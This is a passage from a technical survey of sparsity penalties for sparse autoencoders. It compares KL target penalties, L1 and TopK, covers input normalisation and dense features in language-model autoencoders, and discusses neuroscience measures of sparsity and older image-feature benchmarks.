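In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, the 16,384 features have base firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and an average sample contains 34 of them. A single target firing probability that gives the same average L0 would be 34/16,384, or about 0.002, which is about 190 times too low for the most common feature and four times too high for the rarest. These probabilities are design choices, not measurements from a language model, but a single target would have the same problem on any data with both common and rare features.

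The effect of a target also changes with the width of the autoencoder. If F on/off features all meet the target, the expected L0 is F × ρ:

| Number of features | Expected L0 at ρ = 0.05 | Target needed for an L0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 16,384 | 819 | 0.0031 |
| 131,072 | 6,554 | 0.00038 |

Ng's target of 0.05 gives a sparse description with 100 features, but with 131,072 features it would activate about 6,500 per sample on average. Even 0.01, the low end of Hinton's range, would activate about 1,300. Anyone who doubles the width has to choose between keeping ρ, which doubles the expected L0, and halving ρ, which makes each feature fire half as often. An L1 coefficient doesn't require this choice, because λ is the penalty per unit of activation at any width, although the resulting L0 can still change.

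### How large β must be

The reconstruction error usually pulls a feature's average activation above its target ρ, and β determines how far. Let g be the rate at which the error falls per unit of average activation, and suppose for simplicity that g is constant. When the averages are small, a feature's average settles at roughly ρ/(1 − g/β), so the target has little effect on it unless β is larger than g.

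For example, with ρ = 0.05 and g = 2, the feature's exact average is 0.55 at β = 1, 0.092 at β = 4, and 0.055 at β = 20. Bank and colleagues implicitly set β to 1, which here would make the average eleven times its target.

A very large β forces common and rare features toward the same average activation regardless of the data, which makes reconstruction worse. No single β suits every feature equally well, because g differs between features and changes as the other features learn. Hinton therefore aims only for averages near the target and treats a tight cluster around it as a sign that the penalty is too strong.

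### Estimating averages from batches

Ng's method makes a full pass over the training set before each update to find each feature's average activation, which takes a lot of compute. If the activations fit in memory, the program can reuse them to compute the gradients. Otherwise, it has to run the encoder twice on every sample.

A full pass over the data before every update was practical for a class exercise on image patches. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each autoencoder in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 language models, on at least 4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096. A full pass before every update is impractical at that scale, so a target penalty would have to use an estimate of each unit's average activation.

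Small batches give poor estimates of a rare feature's average activation. An on/off feature that fires on exactly 1% of samples meets a target of 0.01, but in a batch of 100 it is silent with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It fires exactly once, matching the target, in another 37% of batches and more than once in the remaining 26%.

The KL penalty responds to these errors unevenly. If a feature is a sigmoid that outputs 0.001 when inactive and nearly 1 when active, its coefficient is about −9β for a batch in which it never fires and about 0.5β for a batch in which it fires twice, so the upward and downward pushes on its activations don't cancel over many batches. Hinton's adjustment is less sensitive to these errors because it is proportional to q − t, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average.

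The running average also reduces the noise. With a decay rate of 0.9, the estimate is about as precise as an average over 19 independent batches, and with 0.99, about 199. For the feature that fires on 1% of samples, with batches of 100, the typical error falls from 100% of the true frequency to 23% with a decay rate of 0.9 and 7% with 0.99. But the estimate partly reflects older weights, and the decay rate is another number to choose.

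Large batches don't remove the problem if the autoencoder is also wide. With 131,072 features and a target activation rate of 0.00038, a feature that meets its target doesn't activate at all in 21% of batches of 4,096 inputs.

The L1 penalty avoids these problems because it applies to each sample separately. Its average over a random batch of any size is therefore an unbiased estimate of its average over the whole dataset.

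### Objections to the KL penalty

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) gives three reasons for abandoning the KL penalty. The penalty works only for certain targets, the right weight is often very hard to find, and the formula is undefined for a ReLU feature whose average activation exceeds 1. The paper's replacement keeps only each feature's largest activations within a batch, so the sparsity rate is the only sparsity setting to tune.

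The first two objections are based on experience, with no reported experiment, but both are plausible. Low targets are hard to enforce from small batches, and a β below g leaves the average far above its target. The histogram partly addresses the complaint about β, since it lets a user correct a bad value after one run or even during it, but it doesn't help with an unsuitable target.

The ReLU objection is correct but applies only to the KL formula. Ng says that many choices of penalty give reasonable results, and the squared difference is one that avoids the problem. Another way out is to squash each activation before averaging. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source training library, describes a penalty that does this. For feature j it computes

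p̂ⱼ = average over samples of tanh(c · aᵢⱼ · ‖dⱼ‖),

where ‖dⱼ‖ is the length of the feature's decoder weights and c is 4 by default. With a decoder length of 1, an activation of 0.05 counts as 0.20, an activation of 0.5 counts as 0.96, and anything much larger counts as almost 1. The average therefore stays below 1 and approximates the firing frequency. OpenMOSS uses p̂ⱼ to discourage features that fire too often, and sets no target for the rest. But nothing prevents a designer from putting p̂ⱼ into the KL formula, which would make the formula usable with ReLU features.

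### One coefficient with an unknown result

L1 has only one coefficient, λ, but it is hard to predict L0 from its value. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from its interpretability team, report the L0 of autoencoders trained on small language models at three values of λ. All the autoencoders had 131,072 features and were trained for the same number of steps on inputs normalised by the same rule.

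| Source of the activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 |

At λ = 5, L0 ranges from 33 to 70 depending on where the activations come from. Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by five in the one-layer model but by about ten in the MLP (a block of neurons within a layer) of the four-layer model. A user therefore can't measure L0 at one value of λ and use a fixed rule to predict it at others.

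L0 can also change while λ stays the same. Anthropic describes cases in which halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the total activation by less than 1%, but cut L0 by 30%. The objective contains only these two terms, so the loss was almost the same at both L0 values.

We can't use the training loss to choose λ either, because changing λ changes the loss function. A lower loss at a smaller λ doesn't mean a better autoencoder. Anthropic ultimately chooses the coefficients whose features are most useful for later analysis, which requires training several autoencoders and examining them. Lieberum and colleagues had the same problem, although they penalized the number of active features rather than their total activation. For a given number of features, they trained autoencoders at a range of coefficients and released several sparsity levels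 for each location in the model. Their main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoid λ by using TopK, which sets L0 directly. To compare it with L1 at an L0 of 128, they had to interpolate between L1 runs because they could not get an L1 run to reach exactly that value.

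Setting L0 directly makes the search more predictable, but not necessarily shorter. For experiments on Pythia 70M, a small language model, Chaudhry and colleagues tried five values of λ, from 0.0005 to 0.05, and six values of k, from 8 to 256. They searched over k because setting a sparsity level exactly doesn't show whether it is the right level. A user of the target penalty has to search over ρ for the same reason.

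Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), tried to find the right L0 automatically during training by minimising a measure of similarity between decoder directions. This worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real language models. The measure responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, so the search can easily overshoot, and an L0 that falls too low can leave the autoencoder permanently stuck in a poor solution. *SynthSAEBench* solves the easier problem of reaching an L0 chosen by the user, with a controller that adjusts λ during training.

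### Rescaling the inputs

λ varies from one dataset to another partly because the units of the data differ. Suppose we multiply every input by c. A ReLU autoencoder with decoder directions of length 1 can reconstruct the new inputs by multiplying its biases, and hence its activations, by c. This multiplies the squared error by c², but the L1 penalty only by c. If we also multiply λ by c, the whole objective is c² times what it was, and the same features with the same L0 minimise it. If we leave λ unchanged and c is greater than 1, the penalty is too weak and L0 tends to rise.

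Sigmoid activations can't grow in this way. With a linear decoder, the autoencoder keeps its activations unchanged by dividing its encoder weights by c and multiplying its decoder weights by c. The squared error again grows by c², while the KL penalty stays the same, so β has to grow by c². (With weight decay the match is only approximate, since the decoder weights are now larger and the encoder weights smaller.) The same reasoning covers two other penalties:

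| Penalty | Effect of multiplying the inputs by c | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|---|
| L1, ReLU features, decoder length 1 | activations grow by c | multiply λ by c |
| KL target, sigmoid features, linear decoder | activations unchanged | multiply β by c², keep ρ |
| Squared-difference target, ReLU features, decoder length 1 | activations grow by c | multiply ρ by c, keep β |
| Price per active feature, decoder length 1 | number of active features unchanged | multiply the price by c² |

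The squared-difference penalty avoids the ReLU objection, but its target is now in the units of the data rather than a pure number such as 5%.

These adjustments are large in practice. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained autoencoders on the changes that LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, makes to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In one fine-tuned version, the average length of these changes grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Without normalisation, this difference in scale alone would require a λ about 18 times larger at layer 38, or a β about 310 times larger. The paper divided the inputs by their average length and then used a single λ of 0.15 for all 24 autoencoders, after a search that aimed for an L0 of 30 to 50. A forum post, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that when several layers were trained on at once without normalisation, the scale of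 L0 varied from layer to layer.

Normalisation is now standard, but the conventions differ. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average input length is √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues also use one constant, but scale the mean squared length to 1, having found that raw lengths vary by several orders of magnitude between parts of the model. Gao and colleagues scale each input separately to length 1. Under L1, separate scaling also stops an input from activating more features merely because it is larger.

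A coefficient has to be converted when it moves between these conventions. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so Anthropic's scaling would give its activations an average length of about 60. Anthropic's λ of 5 then corresponds to about 0.08 for inputs of average length 1. In the other direction, Prasanth K's 0.15 corresponds to about 9, provided the decoder directions have length 1. After conversion, the two coefficients differ by less than a factor of two.

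Scaling the inputs does not make the same λ give the same sparsity everywhere. Anthropic normalised all its inputs by one rule, and λ = 5 still gave L0 values from 33 to 70. Scale matters much less for TopK, because multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change which k are largest. Stevens's practitioner's guide *Training SAEs* (last updated November 2025) recommends the √n scaling so that k will mean the same thing for models of different sizes, but k doesn't need this correction, even if the scaling helps in other ways.

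### Current advice on setting λ

Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens library, now labels the standard L1 autoencoder a legacy architecture. It calls L1 easy to train but recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK for better performance. JumpReLU is a ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK fixes the average L0 over a batch. Neither this guide nor OpenMOSS's describes a penalty with a target average activation.

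For those who still use L1, the SAELens example sets λ to 5 and normalises the inputs, in line with Anthropic's 2024 default. The default in OpenMOSS's library is 0.00008, which is 62,500 times smaller. The gap presumably comes from how the two libraries scale the inputs and the error term, not from different intended levels of sparsity. A published λ is therefore a useful starting point only when used with the same scaling. Decode Research suggests copying the full configuration of an existing autoencoder, which carries over the scaling along with λ.

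After that, the usual advice is to try several values. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches over both the learning rate and λ for every setting, training each of 24 combinations on 100 million examples. Neighboring values in its grid differ by a factor of roughly three or ten. Steps of this size can skip over a wide range of L0, since in Anthropic's results a fivefold change in λ shifted L0 by a factor of five to ten.

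Most recipes also use warm-up, starting λ at zero and raising it linearly. Decode Research recommends this to avoid dead features. Early in training, the decoder directions are close to random and do little for reconstruction, so a full penalty can permanently turn off ReLU features before they become useful.

Researchers disagree on how long the warm-up should last. It takes the first 5% of training in Anthropic's 2024 recipe and in the SAELens example, and 10% by default in OpenMOSS's library. Lieberum and colleagues use 10,000 steps, about 1% of their shortest runs. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* raises λ throughout training. So does the JumpReLU recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which uses a penalty that levels off for strong activations. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for a short warm-up. They end theirs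 after 100 million tokens so that the penalty stays constant for most of training.

Hinton's recipe and Anthropic's 2025 recipe both set the initial biases by firing frequency. Hinton's starts each unit at its target firing frequency, while Anthropic's starts with about 10,000 features firing on each sample, or 7.6% of a dictionary of 131,072, and relies on the growing penalty to reduce that number.

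## Measurements of how features fire

A well-tuned target penalty brings every feature's average activation close to one low value. The hope, as Osendorfer, Bayer and colleagues (2013) state in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors*, is that if each feature is active on few samples, each sample will be described by few features. Neither the target penalty nor the L1 penalty has a term for how activity is distributed across samples, so whether a given code describes each sample with few features has to be measured.

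Osendorfer and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 512 hidden units on image patches, using a target of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 0.2. If every unit meets the target, a patch activates about 26 units on average. They found the model very sensitive to the weight. When it was too high, some patches activated no units and the results got drastically worse. If the units fired independently, each on 5% of patches, only about four patches in a trillion would activate none. So either the average activations had fallen far below the target, or the units had come to fire on the same patches. A stronger penalty should hold the averages closer to the target, which favours the second explanation, but unstable training could cause the first.

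### Measuring a code in both directions

The same question came up earlier in neuroscience, because researchers often measured how selective single neurons were and took high selectivity as evidence that few neurons respond to any one image. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that the selectivity of single neurons and the share of neurons responding to an image are different properties.

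Willmore and Tolhurst compared several biologically inspired ways of coding images, including principal components and Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They measured per-feature sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a unit's responses are mostly near their average with a few extreme values. For per-sample sparsity they used three measures:

- **Population kurtosis** applies the same formula to the responses of all units to one image.
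- **Activity sparseness** is the share of units whose response to an image stays below a threshold. For ReLU features with a threshold of zero, it equals 1 − L0/F, where F is the number of features.
- **Treves–Rolls sparseness** compares the average response with the average squared response.

Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, write the Treves–Rolls measure as

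TR = [1 − (Σᵢ |rᵢ| / N)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / N)] / (1 − 1/N).

TR measures per-feature sparsity when the r's are one unit's responses to N images, and per-sample sparsity when they are the responses of N units to one image. It is 0 when all N responses are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero.

The three per-sample measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with them. Principal components had the highest per-sample sparsity. Gabor-like codes had rather low per-sample sparsity, although researchers had often assumed they were sparse per sample because their units had high lifetime kurtosis.

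The result for principal components arises because the same few components respond strongly to almost every image, while the rest respond weakly. Suppose four units respond to every image with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1. The per-sample TR is 0.79, even though no unit distinguishes between images and each unit's per-feature TR is 0. Dividing each unit's responses by their typical size makes every response 1, and the per-sample TR also drops to 0. Berkes and colleagues rescale responses this way before measuring per-sample sparsity.

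The ranking of codes also depends on how the images are prepared. Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst found in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding* that preprocessing and filter size both shifted the sparseness scores. After they controlled for both, Olshausen and Field's sparse code was somewhat sparser than principal components, but by less than one might have expected. They needed a measure of dispersal, meaning how evenly activity is spread across units, to separate the two codes clearly. The top score for principal components may therefore change with different preprocessing or filter sizes, but a high per-sample score can clearly come from a code in which the same units are always active.

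### What kurtosis leaves out

Kurtosis is a poor stand-in for firing frequency. It is the average fourth power of each response's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, usually with 3 subtracted so that a normal distribution scores zero. With that subtraction, an on/off feature with firing frequency p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. The Treves–Rolls measure for the same feature is 1 − p when there are many samples.

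| Firing frequency | Kurtosis | Treves–Rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.95 |
| 50% | −2 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 15 | 0.05 |

A feature that is on 95% of the time has the same kurtosis as one that is on 5% of the time. Adding a constant to all of a feature's activations also leaves its kurtosis unchanged, even though this can raise its firing frequency from 1% to 100%.

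Averaging kurtosis over features makes matters worse, because very rare features dominate the average. If 1,000 on/off features each fire on 5% of samples, their average kurtosis is 15 and the average L0 is 50. If half of them instead fire on 9.9% of samples and the other half on 0.1%, the average L0 is still 50, but the average kurtosis is about 500.

The 2001 result doesn't carry over directly to firing frequency, because the average L0 always equals the sum of the firing frequencies. For a fixed number of features, the average firing frequency and average L0 therefore rise and fall together. The result is still relevant beyond the averages, since we can't tell from how rarely each feature fires whether the active features are spread over the samples or bunched on a few of them.

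### Selective neurons with overlapping responses

Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 model neurons on natural images with a learning rule that makes each neuron selective but doesn't let the neurons influence one another. Each neuron learned to respond sparsely, but most learned nearly the same thing, and the population covered only about four orientations, mainly vertical.

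They then divided each neuron's response to an image by a signal that grows with the total activity of all the neurons on that image. When many neurons respond to the same image, each learns less from it, so some of them can learn something else. The average overlap between two neurons' filters fell from 0.24 to 0.073 in one version of the network. Per-sample sparsity rose slightly, while per-feature sparsity fell slightly.

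Dispersal was higher in the original network because of redundancy, since neurons that all respond in the same way have very even activity. A target penalty encourages rare and roughly equal activity, but the original network described images badly even though its neurons were selective and evenly active. However, it lacked a reconstruction term, which penalises this kind of duplication in an autoencoder.

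### Recordings from visual cortex

Per-neuron and per-sample sparsity sometimes rise and fall together in real neurons. Berkes and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood while the animals watched scenes from a film. Per-neuron sparsity and both measures of per-sample sparsity fell with age (the correlations were −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79). In three rats, all the measures rose as anaesthesia deepened.

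Lehky and colleagues measured the responses of 674 neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, to the same 806 photographs. Measured by kurtosis, per-sample sparsity (across neurons for each photograph) exceeded per-neuron selectivity (across photographs for each neuron), mainly because some neurons had a much larger range of responses than others. Principal components show a stronger form of the same effect. Berkes and colleagues say that the two averages match when neurons fire independently, but the monkey data suggest that the neurons must also respond on similar scales.

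Imaging of the monkey primary visual cortex seems to show the opposite. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* measured per-sample sparsity directly and found it comparable to per-neuron sparsity, with about 0.5% of neurons reaching at least half their maximum response to a given image. The two agree partly because their averages must be equal for on/off responses if both use the same neurons, images and threshold.

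An average like this also combines neurons that respond at very different rates. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, found that 12 of 89 neurons responded to fewer than 5% of natural images and half responded to more than 25%. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reviews similar evidence that sparsity varies widely between neighbouring cells, and that it doesn't increase from the primary visual cortex to area V4, a later stage of processing. A single target for all units would not describe any of these populations well.

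### Firing frequencies in language-model autoencoders

Features in language-model autoencoders differ even more in how often they fire. The figures from Bricken and colleagues imply that their Arabic-script feature fires on at most about 0.16% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, some on more than 30%.

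Features with closely related functions can also differ in how often they fire. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's final layer, Sun and colleagues found features that raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with certain letters. One for the letter T fires on 16% of tokens, while one for words starting with "br" fires on 0.6%.

Sun and colleagues don't give the overall share of dense features at layer 25, but it can be estimated from other figures. About 0.4% of the features there align with directions that have little direct effect on the next token. Three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of all dense features, so roughly 0.75% of the layer's features are dense. The layer also has 21 dense letter features, which are 20% of its dense features, so it has about 105 dense features in total. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they add more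 than 10 to the average L0, and a small share of the features can thus account for a noticeable part of the per-sample activity.

The share of features counted as dead depends on how much text is checked. A feature that fires on one token in ten million has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of a million tokens, but almost no chance of not firing in 100 million, the number that Sun and colleagues used to measure some of their autoencoders. The real chances of missing such a feature are higher because neighbouring tokens are related. Shares of dead features are comparable only if they were measured on samples of similar size.

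It is also hard to tell from the number of dead features what caused them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that dead features can appear when a dictionary has more features than the layer has concepts. An L1 penalty that is too strong early in training can also produce them, and the histogram has the same spike at zero in both cases.

### How much of the activity a few features carry

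Firing frequency doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang also measure a feature's share of the total activation on each token, which they call dominance, across hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequent features account for 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some they account for more than 30%. If all features had equal shares, ten of them would account for 0.25% in the smallest autoencoder and far less in the largest.

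A lower L0 tends to come with higher dominance. This held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture among the autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity splits the data into finer units or mostly suppresses weak features, leaving a few strong ones dominant.

Under L1, some of this concentration would occur even if the features didn't change, because shrinkage reduces weak activations by a larger proportion. When activations of 10 and 0.6 shrink to 9.5 and 0.1, the stronger feature's share rises from 94% to 99%. The weakest features switch off, which also lowers L0. But Zhang and Wang's autoencoders cover several architectures, so L1 shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

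### Whether dense features mean anything

Dense features could be a failure of training, in which case a penalty that removed them would do no harm. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions that its dense features span, and set the model's activations along those directions to zero. They then trained a new autoencoder on the remaining activations. As a control, they did the same with the directions of an equal number of non-dense features.

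With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features, the new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, while the control still learned many. If dense features were artifacts of training, the new autoencoder should have learned new ones in the remaining directions. Longer training also didn't reduce the number of dense features.

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A ReLU feature's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive on half the tokens and negative on the other half, each feature is dense, firing on 50% of tokens, but the pair adds only one active feature per token.

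Sun and colleagues worked out what some of the dense features do:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some fire on content words such as nouns and verbs.
- One pair is closely related to how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it lowers that uncertainty.
- Some seem to stand for whatever the current text is about, so their meaning changes from one text to another.

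The last group is the most surprising. Sun and colleagues checked it by steering the model's activations along a feature's direction and having another language model judge which topic the resulting text matched. For the best pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it was given examples of the feature from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. This fits a feature whose meaning depends on context, although they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

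They explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Zhang and Wang's benchmark gives this suspicion some support, since its most dominant features are less interpretable and more redundant than the others. Here, a feature is interpretable if a language model can describe when it fires and the description predicts its activity on new text. A feature that tracks the model's uncertainty could fail this test and still be useful. There is good evidence that dense features as a group carry information, but much weaker evidence that each one has a clear meaning.

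### Variation in L0 between tokens

Zhang and Wang list the mean L0 as the established measure of per-sample sparsity, but a mean doesn't show how much L0 varies between tokens. TopK fixes L0 at k if the k largest activations are all positive, while under L1 it can change with each token's content and scale.

The firing frequencies determine how much L0 would vary if features fired independently. Its variance would be the sum of p(1 − p) over all features, where p is a feature's firing frequency. This sum is never more than the mean L0, so for a mean of 70 the standard deviation would be at most about 8.4. A measured standard deviation above the value for independent features would show that features tend to fire together, and one below it would show that they tend to exclude each other, as opposite pairs do. For example, fifty pairs in which exactly one feature is always active add 50 to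 the L0 of every token and nothing to its variation, while a hundred independent features that each fire half the time add 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

Sun and colleagues found dense features in the middle layers that stay on for long stretches of text. If several of them switch on in the same passage, L0 rises for the whole passage. A histogram of firing frequencies doesn't show this rise, so one also has to plot L0 for each token.

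### Inferring the penalty from the code

Berkes and colleagues found that sparsity fell as young ferrets gained visual experience, and argued that the visual cortex therefore does not actively maximise sparsity. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* undermines this inference by showing that models trained on an objective that rewards sparsity can still become less sparse as they learn.

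Sun and colleagues found dense features, which fire often, in autoencoders that use JumpReLU or TopK without an L1 penalty, and in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. L1 may still make dense features more or less common, and it has no term against an individual feature that fires often. The ablation experiment by Sun and colleagues doesn't measure the effect of a penalty, because it changed the data and kept the training method the same. Measuring that effect requires training autoencoders of the same width on the same data with different penalties.

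## Image experiments with target penalties and their replacements

Between 2011 and 2015, computer-vision researchers tested many ways of learning features from unlabelled images, using the same image collections. They usually judged the features by training a simple classifier on them and measuring its accuracy on new images. Simpler methods without a target penalty often did as well or better, but this accuracy is weak evidence of how sparse the codes were.

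### Target penalties against K-means

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared sparse autoencoders, sparse restricted Boltzmann machines and K-means. The autoencoders had sigmoid features and a target penalty, and the Boltzmann machines had the same type of penalty. K-means is a clustering method that summarises the data by K typical patches, called centroids, and has no sparsity penalty. Each method went through the same steps:

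1. Cut random patches from unlabelled images and give them all the same brightness and contrast.
2. Learn up to 1,600 features from the patches.
3. Compute the features at every position in a labelled image, and add up each feature's activations within each quarter of the image.
4. Train a linear classifier on these sums.

The autoencoders and Boltzmann machines needed a target, a weight decay and other settings. Coates and colleagues chose these by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out images. They repeated the search for each patch size but not for each number of features, because a full search would have taken too much computation. Reusing the settings may have handicapped the penalised methods, since keeping the same target while going from 100 to 1,600 features multiplies the expected number of active features by 16. K-means had none of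 these settings, but every method needed cross-validation to choose the patch size.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The methods used 1,600 features in every row except the last.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (target penalty) | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse Boltzmann machine (target penalty) | 72.4% | 96.2% |
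| K-means, one active feature per patch | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, about half the features active | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, about half of 4,000 features active | 79.6% | 97.2% |

The two versions of K-means learn centroids the same way and differ only in how they turn a patch into activations. The "hard" version activates only the nearest centroid. The "triangle" version activates every centroid closer to the patch than average, and activates closer ones more strongly. On CIFAR-10, switching from hard to triangle raised accuracy by 9.3 points, about twice the 4.5-point gap between the triangle version and the autoencoder. The best code was hardly sparse, with about 800 of 1,600 features active on each patch.

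These results are good evidence that tuning a target penalty wasn't worth the effort for this task, but much weaker evidence about sparsity, because other choices had effects of similar size. For example, computing features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 3 points. On NORB, all the methods scored within about a point of each other, and Coates and colleagues attribute the results more to the network's structure than to the learning algorithm.

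### Sparse filtering

Sparse filtering has only one setting, the number of features. It drops the target and the penalty weight, and also the reconstruction error. As Ngiam and colleagues describe it, the algorithm has four steps:

1. For each sample x and each feature with weights w, compute √(10⁻⁸ + (w·x)²), which is almost exactly the absolute value of w·x.
2. Divide each feature's activations by the square root of their summed squares over all samples. Every feature then has the same mean square.
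3. Divide each sample's activations by the square root of their summed squares over all features. Every sample's list of activations then has length 1.
4. Change the weights to reduce the sum of all the resulting values.

The last step minimises an L1 penalty, but because of the third step, that penalty depends on how activity is spread across the features in a sample, not on its overall strength. If k features are equally active on a sample, each has the value 1/√k after the third step, and together they add √k to the sum. Under an ordinary L1 penalty, one feature at strength 5 adds as much as five features at strength 1. In sparse filtering, the single feature adds 1 and the five features add about 2.2.

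The four-by-four tables of on/off activations show what the two normalisations do together.

| Penalty | Diagonal | One feature active on every sample | One sample activating every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ | λ | λ |
| KL target, ρ = ¼ | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Sparse filtering | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The sparse filtering values follow from the tiny constant in step 1, which makes the activation of inactive features 0.0001 instead of zero. If one feature is always active and the others are dead, step 2 scales every feature to the same constant value, so all four count as equally active on every sample. If one sample activates every feature, each of the other samples has four equal tiny activations, which step 3 scales up to ½ each. Both tables therefore get the worst possible score, and only the diagonal gets the best.

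Ngiam and colleagues argue that if samples are sparse and features are equally active, each feature will be sparse too. This can fail badly for graded activations, even when every sample is very sparse. Suppose there are 100 samples and 101 features. Feature 1 has activation 1 on every sample, and each of the other features has activation 10 on a different sample and 0 elsewhere. All the features have the same mean square and each sample has only two active features, yet feature 1 is not sparse at all. Sparse filtering barely penalizes this, since each sample adds 1.09 to the sum it minimizes, and the least a sample can add is 1.

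The argument does limit how strong a dense feature can be. In this example, feature 1 accounts for only about 1% of each sample's total squared activation. Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014) also object, in *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, that equal mean squares don't guarantee few activations per feature. Ngiam and colleagues report that their trained features became sparse in this sense, but give no figures.

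Zennaro and Chen (2018), in *Towards understanding sparse filtering*, prove that the sparse filtering objective is lowest when each sample has exactly one active feature, the sparsest possible code, but note that gradient descent can settle on a solution with more. They also explain that the method can work without a reconstruction error because inputs that point in nearly the same direction receive nearly the same code, which keeps some of the structure of the data.

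Ngiam and colleagues tested sparse filtering on STL-10, a dataset of larger colour photographs with 100,000 unlabelled images but only 100 labelled training images per class.

| Features | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 31.8% |
| Sparse filtering's architecture with random weights | 50.2% |
| K-means, about half the features active | 51.5% |
| Sparse filtering | 53.5% |

Random weights account for 18.4 of the 21.7 points that sparse filtering gained over raw pixels, and learning the features added the other 3.3. The comparison didn't include a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show how a target penalty would have scored. When Ngiam and colleagues compared training times on patches of 32 by 32 pixels, neither sparse autoencoders nor sparse coding converged within three hours.

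### Fixing both kinds of sparsity

Romero and colleagues enforced per-sample and per-feature sparsity at once. Their algorithm builds a table of ideal activations in which each sample has exactly one active feature and every feature is active equally often, then trains the network to match it. To fill in the table, it goes through the samples one at a time, picking the feature with the highest output after subtracting an amount that grows each time that feature is picked. With 1,600 features, each is active on about 0.06% of samples.

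This method reached 56.6% on STL-10, compared with 53.5% for sparse filtering. The comparison with OMP-1 is more useful because OMP-1 also represents each training sample by a single feature but doesn't require equal use of the features. When Romero and colleagues used the same sparse coding procedure to compute the final activations for both, their method scored 61.0% and OMP-1 scored 59.0%. Equal use of features may explain the difference, but the two methods also differed in their training objectives and image preparation.

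The method fixes the number of active features at one, so it has no sparsity setting to tune. This constraint is a strong assumption about the data, and the best score came from a procedure that dropped this constraint after training.

### Keeping k features on each sample

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) object that a KL penalty makes each feature rarely active without guaranteeing a sparse code for each input. Their alternative sets the number of active features directly. The encoder computes all the features, keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The decoder reconstructs the input from those k features, and only they receive a gradient. Language-model researchers now call this rule TopK.

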